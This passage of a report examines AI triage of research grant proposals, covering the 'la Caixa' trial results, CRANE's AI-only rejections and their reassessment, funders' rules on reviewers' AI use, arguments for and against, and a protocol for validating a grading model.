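One of the 86 proposals that the trial would have removed won funding in the normal process. If about 5% of all proposals won, there were roughly 27 winners, and removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about four of them. The system did much better than chance, but one lost project is too few for a precise estimate. The true loss could be from almost nothing to about 19% of winners.

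The human check helped less than its place in the design suggests. Both checkers had agreed to remove the proposal that won. They were clearly willing to overrule the models, but none of the proposals they rescued won. None of the 30 they rescued in the trial reached the interview stage, and only one of the 35 they rescued in 2023 did.

The foundation had also mixed 13 unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones, and both checkers discarded one that went on to win funding. This error was entirely human, because in live use the models would have passed that proposal straight to full review. Its description, like that of the other lost winner, was very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. The checkers complained afterwards that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal might sway them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that checkers have an incentive to agree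 with the models, and want the foundation to remind them that wrongly rescuing a proposal does far less harm than wrongly removing one.

The other safeguards are fairly strong. The models see no personal information about applicants, and before the trial the foundation looked for signs of gender and geographical bias in its past reviews and found none. The foundation can also show which sections of a proposal pushed it towards the bottom class. But in 2024 applicants had no way to contest a confirmed rejection, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their main concern.

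Since the trial, removed proposals no longer get full reviews, so the foundation can't tell how many winners it is losing. It also plans to retrain the models each year and to treat removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though nobody has scored them. If the system wrongly removes a proposal with an unusual method one year, it may learn to remove similar proposals the next.

The saving in work is modest. At least three experts review each proposal, so removing 76 in 2025 saved at least 228 full reviews but required 244 quick readings by checkers. Some checkers doubted that this was worthwhile and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation rejected the lottery, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach full review are still immature.

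### CRANE: rejection before anyone read the proposals

CRANE is a UK network of cybersecurity researchers funded by UKRI through EPSRC. In June 2026 it invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, offering awards of up to £50,000 from a total of about £580,000. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any human saw them. After protests from academics, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

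The call document told applicants that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals" (CRANE, 2026), but not that AI would reject half of them. In the same sentence, CRANE promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Elsewhere, it assigned the panel to identify proposals that were not fundable. An applicant could reasonably have expected AI to sort or summarise the proposals for people who would then read them. Instead, the proposals that AI rejected had no accountable reviewer, and the panel could rank only the remaining half.

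Cutting half of the applications was also far more ambitious than what "la Caixa" attempts. If CRANE's tool agreed with reviewers about as well as Gemma 3 27B did, it would have rejected about 35% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top fifth. A human check would have caught some of these, although half of the applications is a lot to check. A trial on past applications could have revealed the problem, but the network probably had few suitable ones because this was its first main call.

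CRANE had invited proposals on several topics, including how to keep meaningful human control when people work with AI. The proposals were at most 4,000 words long, so the AI can't have saved much reading. The repeat review also used up time that the projects needed, since CRANE had planned for them to start between October and December and finish by June 2027.

### What funders allow

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, sets some of the clearest limits on reviewers' use of AI. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026) tells reviewers not to delegate the evaluation or disclose the proposal. Sending any part of a proposal to an outside chatbot breaks the disclosure rule. Running a model on their own computer avoids that, but reviewers still may not ask it to summarise the proposal instead of reading it themselves, to judge the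 method or novelty, or to draft a review. They also may not ask a model whether their own review has missed an important point. They may use AI to polish their language and to search for information on the proposal's topic.

These rules would prohibit several of the less consequential uses in the table. For example, a list of questions about the basalt proposal would count as assessing its merit, even if a soil scientist wrote the review. But the ERC wrote the guidelines for reviewers, so they don't settle whether a funder's own staff could use a grader for routine checks.

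In the US, NIH has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or critique applications since June 2023, as AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023) reports. NIH said that nobody can guarantee where such tools send or store the data. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban and also limited how many applications one researcher may submit. In December 2023, NSF told its reviewers not to upload any proposal content to generative AI tools it had not approved, so it could still allow some tools later.

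Another US agency, ARPA-H, which funds ambitious health research, has gone further. It has disclosed that a language model will process proposal text in one programme, according to *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a blog post from Granted AI, which sells grant-writing tools. The model will extract claims and features for human reviewers to examine, and ARPA-H has not said that the model will score or rank anything. Granted AI calls the disclosure the first official one of its kind by a US agency.

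UKRI is starting with its trial on past applications, which can't affect any applicant. It is separately testing desk rejection by its own staff, and has promised to keep human judgment central to funding decisions. UKRI has also opened data on up to 2,000 proposals for AI trials, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes one project with this kind of access, which simulates panels in which AI screens out weak proposals, acts as a third reviewer, combines the reviews, or scores single criteria such as originality.

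Individuals can also face penalties. Under UKRI's *use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, if an allegation of misconduct with generative AI is even partly upheld, UKRI may reject the person's current applications or bar them from applying again, possibly permanently.

Most funders that use machine learning don't use it to judge merit. Of the five case studies listed in *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook from the Research on Research Institute, only the one on "la Caixa" is about scoring proposals before review. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for instance, uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers.

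### The case for wider use

The fairest comparison for a model's grade is the human review that funders can actually provide, which is becoming less thorough. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications awaiting review for January 2027, already above the previous record of 33,640. Most NIH review meetings will discuss only 30% to 35% of their applications instead of the usual half. Some of the pressure comes from meetings that NIH missed during a 2025 gap in government funding, but the number of applications is itself unprecedented.

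NSF has also reduced its requirement from the usual three or more reviews to a minimum of two, one of which NSF staff may write, according to an internal memo described in Briefly's *NSF Lowers Grant Review Requirements, NIH Hunts for Phrases*. If NSF's reviewers resemble the UK ones, adding a model like Gemma 3 27B would make up about half of what NSF loses by dropping the third review, for very little money.

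Delay is another problem with the present system. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* notes that funders sometimes receive more than 100 proposals for each award and that many applicants wait a long time for a rejection. UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031 (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*). A grader can return its comments the same day, but this speeds up the decision only if the funder would otherwise have been waiting for reviewers.

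Funders have other ways to reduce the load, and they should compare AI with them. UKRI plans to limit the number of applications to some calls and to have applicants review each other's proposals more often. These measures also have drawbacks. Salmon cites an earlier review which warned that limits on applications shift selection to universities, some of which may be less experienced at it.

Supporters of AI review also argue that it would be more consistent. Human decisions do shift between stages. In the 2020 "la Caixa" round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews, although the interviews may have revealed something new. Averaging enough runs can make an AI grader repeatable, so that it applies the same standard to every proposal. Whether this is fairer depends on the standard. A repeatable preference for confident prose would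 disadvantage the same applicants every time, whereas the quirks of different reviewers partly cancel out.

### The case against

An applicant rejected by a human reviewer can ask the funder for reasons, and somebody has to defend the reviewer's judgment, even if it was wrong. If a model rejects a proposal by itself, the funder has a score and perhaps some comments, which may not explain the score. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues treat the human check at "la Caixa" as the way to comply. For this check to provide accountability, the checker needs enough time to disagree with the model and must sign the decision, and applicants need someone to appeal to.

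Confidentiality is easier to solve. A funder can run an open model on its own computers, or sign a contract that stops the provider from storing the text or training on it. The ERC's rules accept a university system with such a contract, but only for uses that don't delegate the assessment. A funder that solves confidentiality still has to decide whether a model should judge merit at all. A model run on the funder's own computers may also be weaker than the commercial ones that performed best in tests with planted errors.

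Shared errors become more serious as more funders adopt similar graders. Suppose a strong proposal has a 35% chance of being graded in the lowest half at any one funder, and the soil chemist applies to three funders that each reject that half. If the funders' errors are unrelated, the chance that all three reject her is 0.35³, or about 4%. If they use the same grader with the same instructions, the chance is close to 35%. Using models from different companies would help less than it seems, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

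Unusual research is probably the most likely to be wrongly screened out. The "la Caixa" models look for statistical similarity to past proposals, and the foundation warned its checkers that very innovative work might be flagged for that reason. The winner that the models flagged in the trial is consistent with this warning, though the checkers also discarded an unusual winner that the models had passed. Technopolis Group cites a 2026 study of a national programme in India, which found that automated screening could exclude promising proposals before any expert saw them. A general-purpose model with a rubric doesn't learn directly from one funder's past winners, so it may be less prone to this error, but nobody has shown that it is.

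Judging the applicant more than the text could make matters worse. Times Higher Education reports a proposal to judge researchers mainly on their records, with AI shortlisting those whose records match the claims in their applications. Polished prose would then count for less, but researchers in neglected areas would have less to show. Trattner and LaRosa warn that even if each rejection is defensible, together they can leave a whole area unable to compete. They suggest small preparation grants for good questions that aren't yet ready. A funder could offer these to some applicants it would otherwise reject at triage.

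If a grader is as accurate as those in the published tests on real applications, these arguments support using it to list checkable objections and, where reviewers are scarce, to provide an extra score that the panel sees separately. Triage of a small share of proposals is defensible if the funder keeps measuring the loss of good proposals. The published evidence falls far short of supporting rejection by a model alone. A much more accurate grader could change that, but the funder would have to confirm that accuracy on its own proposals.

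### A validation protocol

Suppose a funder wants to flag the lowest-graded tenth of its proposals for human confirmation. Before testing, it should fix the model version, the instructions and the cutoff, and write down how many good proposals it is willing to lose. Otherwise it will be tempted to adjust the cutoff until the results look acceptable.

The funder can test a cutoff on past proposals by grading several hundred that all received full reviews and counting how many winners and top-fifth proposals fall below it. Recent rounds are best because applicants now write with the help of models. If none of 60 winners falls below the cutoff, the true loss rate could still be about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 winners, with none below the cutoff.

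The next step is to plant flaws, such as a doubled salary, in some sound proposals and compare the grades and objections for the original and flawed versions. The comparison shows whether the grader responds to the research.

To check how polish affects the grade, the funder runs the two-by-two test described earlier. If a plainly written proposal for a strong project falls below the cutoff and a polished proposal for a weak one doesn't, the grader isn't ready for triage.

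A funder should compare flagging rates by gender, career stage, institution, field and first language, and between interdisciplinary and other proposals. In the 2025 "la Caixa" round, the two-stage triage removed 38 of 316 proposals led by women (12.0%) and 37 of 395 led by men (9.4%). This gap could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,200 proposals in each group, or roughly seven such rounds, so a small funder can't establish fairness by comparing rates alone. It can also alter one detail in a proposal, such as the name of the university, and see whether the grade changes.

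Once the system is live, the funder audits it by sending a random sample of the proposals it would have removed to full review, without telling the reviewers which they are. This is the only way to keep measuring how many fundable proposals the system would reject. If 20 sampled proposals get full reviews and none is fundable, the true fundable share of rejections could still be as high as 14%, so the funder should combine the results of several rounds. The funder should also add some unflagged proposals to the checkers' pile, as "la Caixa" did in its trial, to test whether the checkers are reading what they are given.

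A new model version, a reworded rubric or a different kind of call for proposals can move proposals across the cutoff. To check for this, the funder can keep a fixed set of old proposals, some with planted flaws, and grade them again after every change. If the funder runs an open model on its own computers, no provider can alter or withdraw it mid-round. Even if the funder changes nothing, applicants will learn what earns high grades, so an annual retest should include proposals from the latest round.

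A grader that fails one of these tests may still be suitable for a use with lower stakes. For example, if it flags too many unusual proposals to be trusted with triage, the soil chemist could still use it to find out that her budget pays a technician for 18 months when there is no work for the technician to do.
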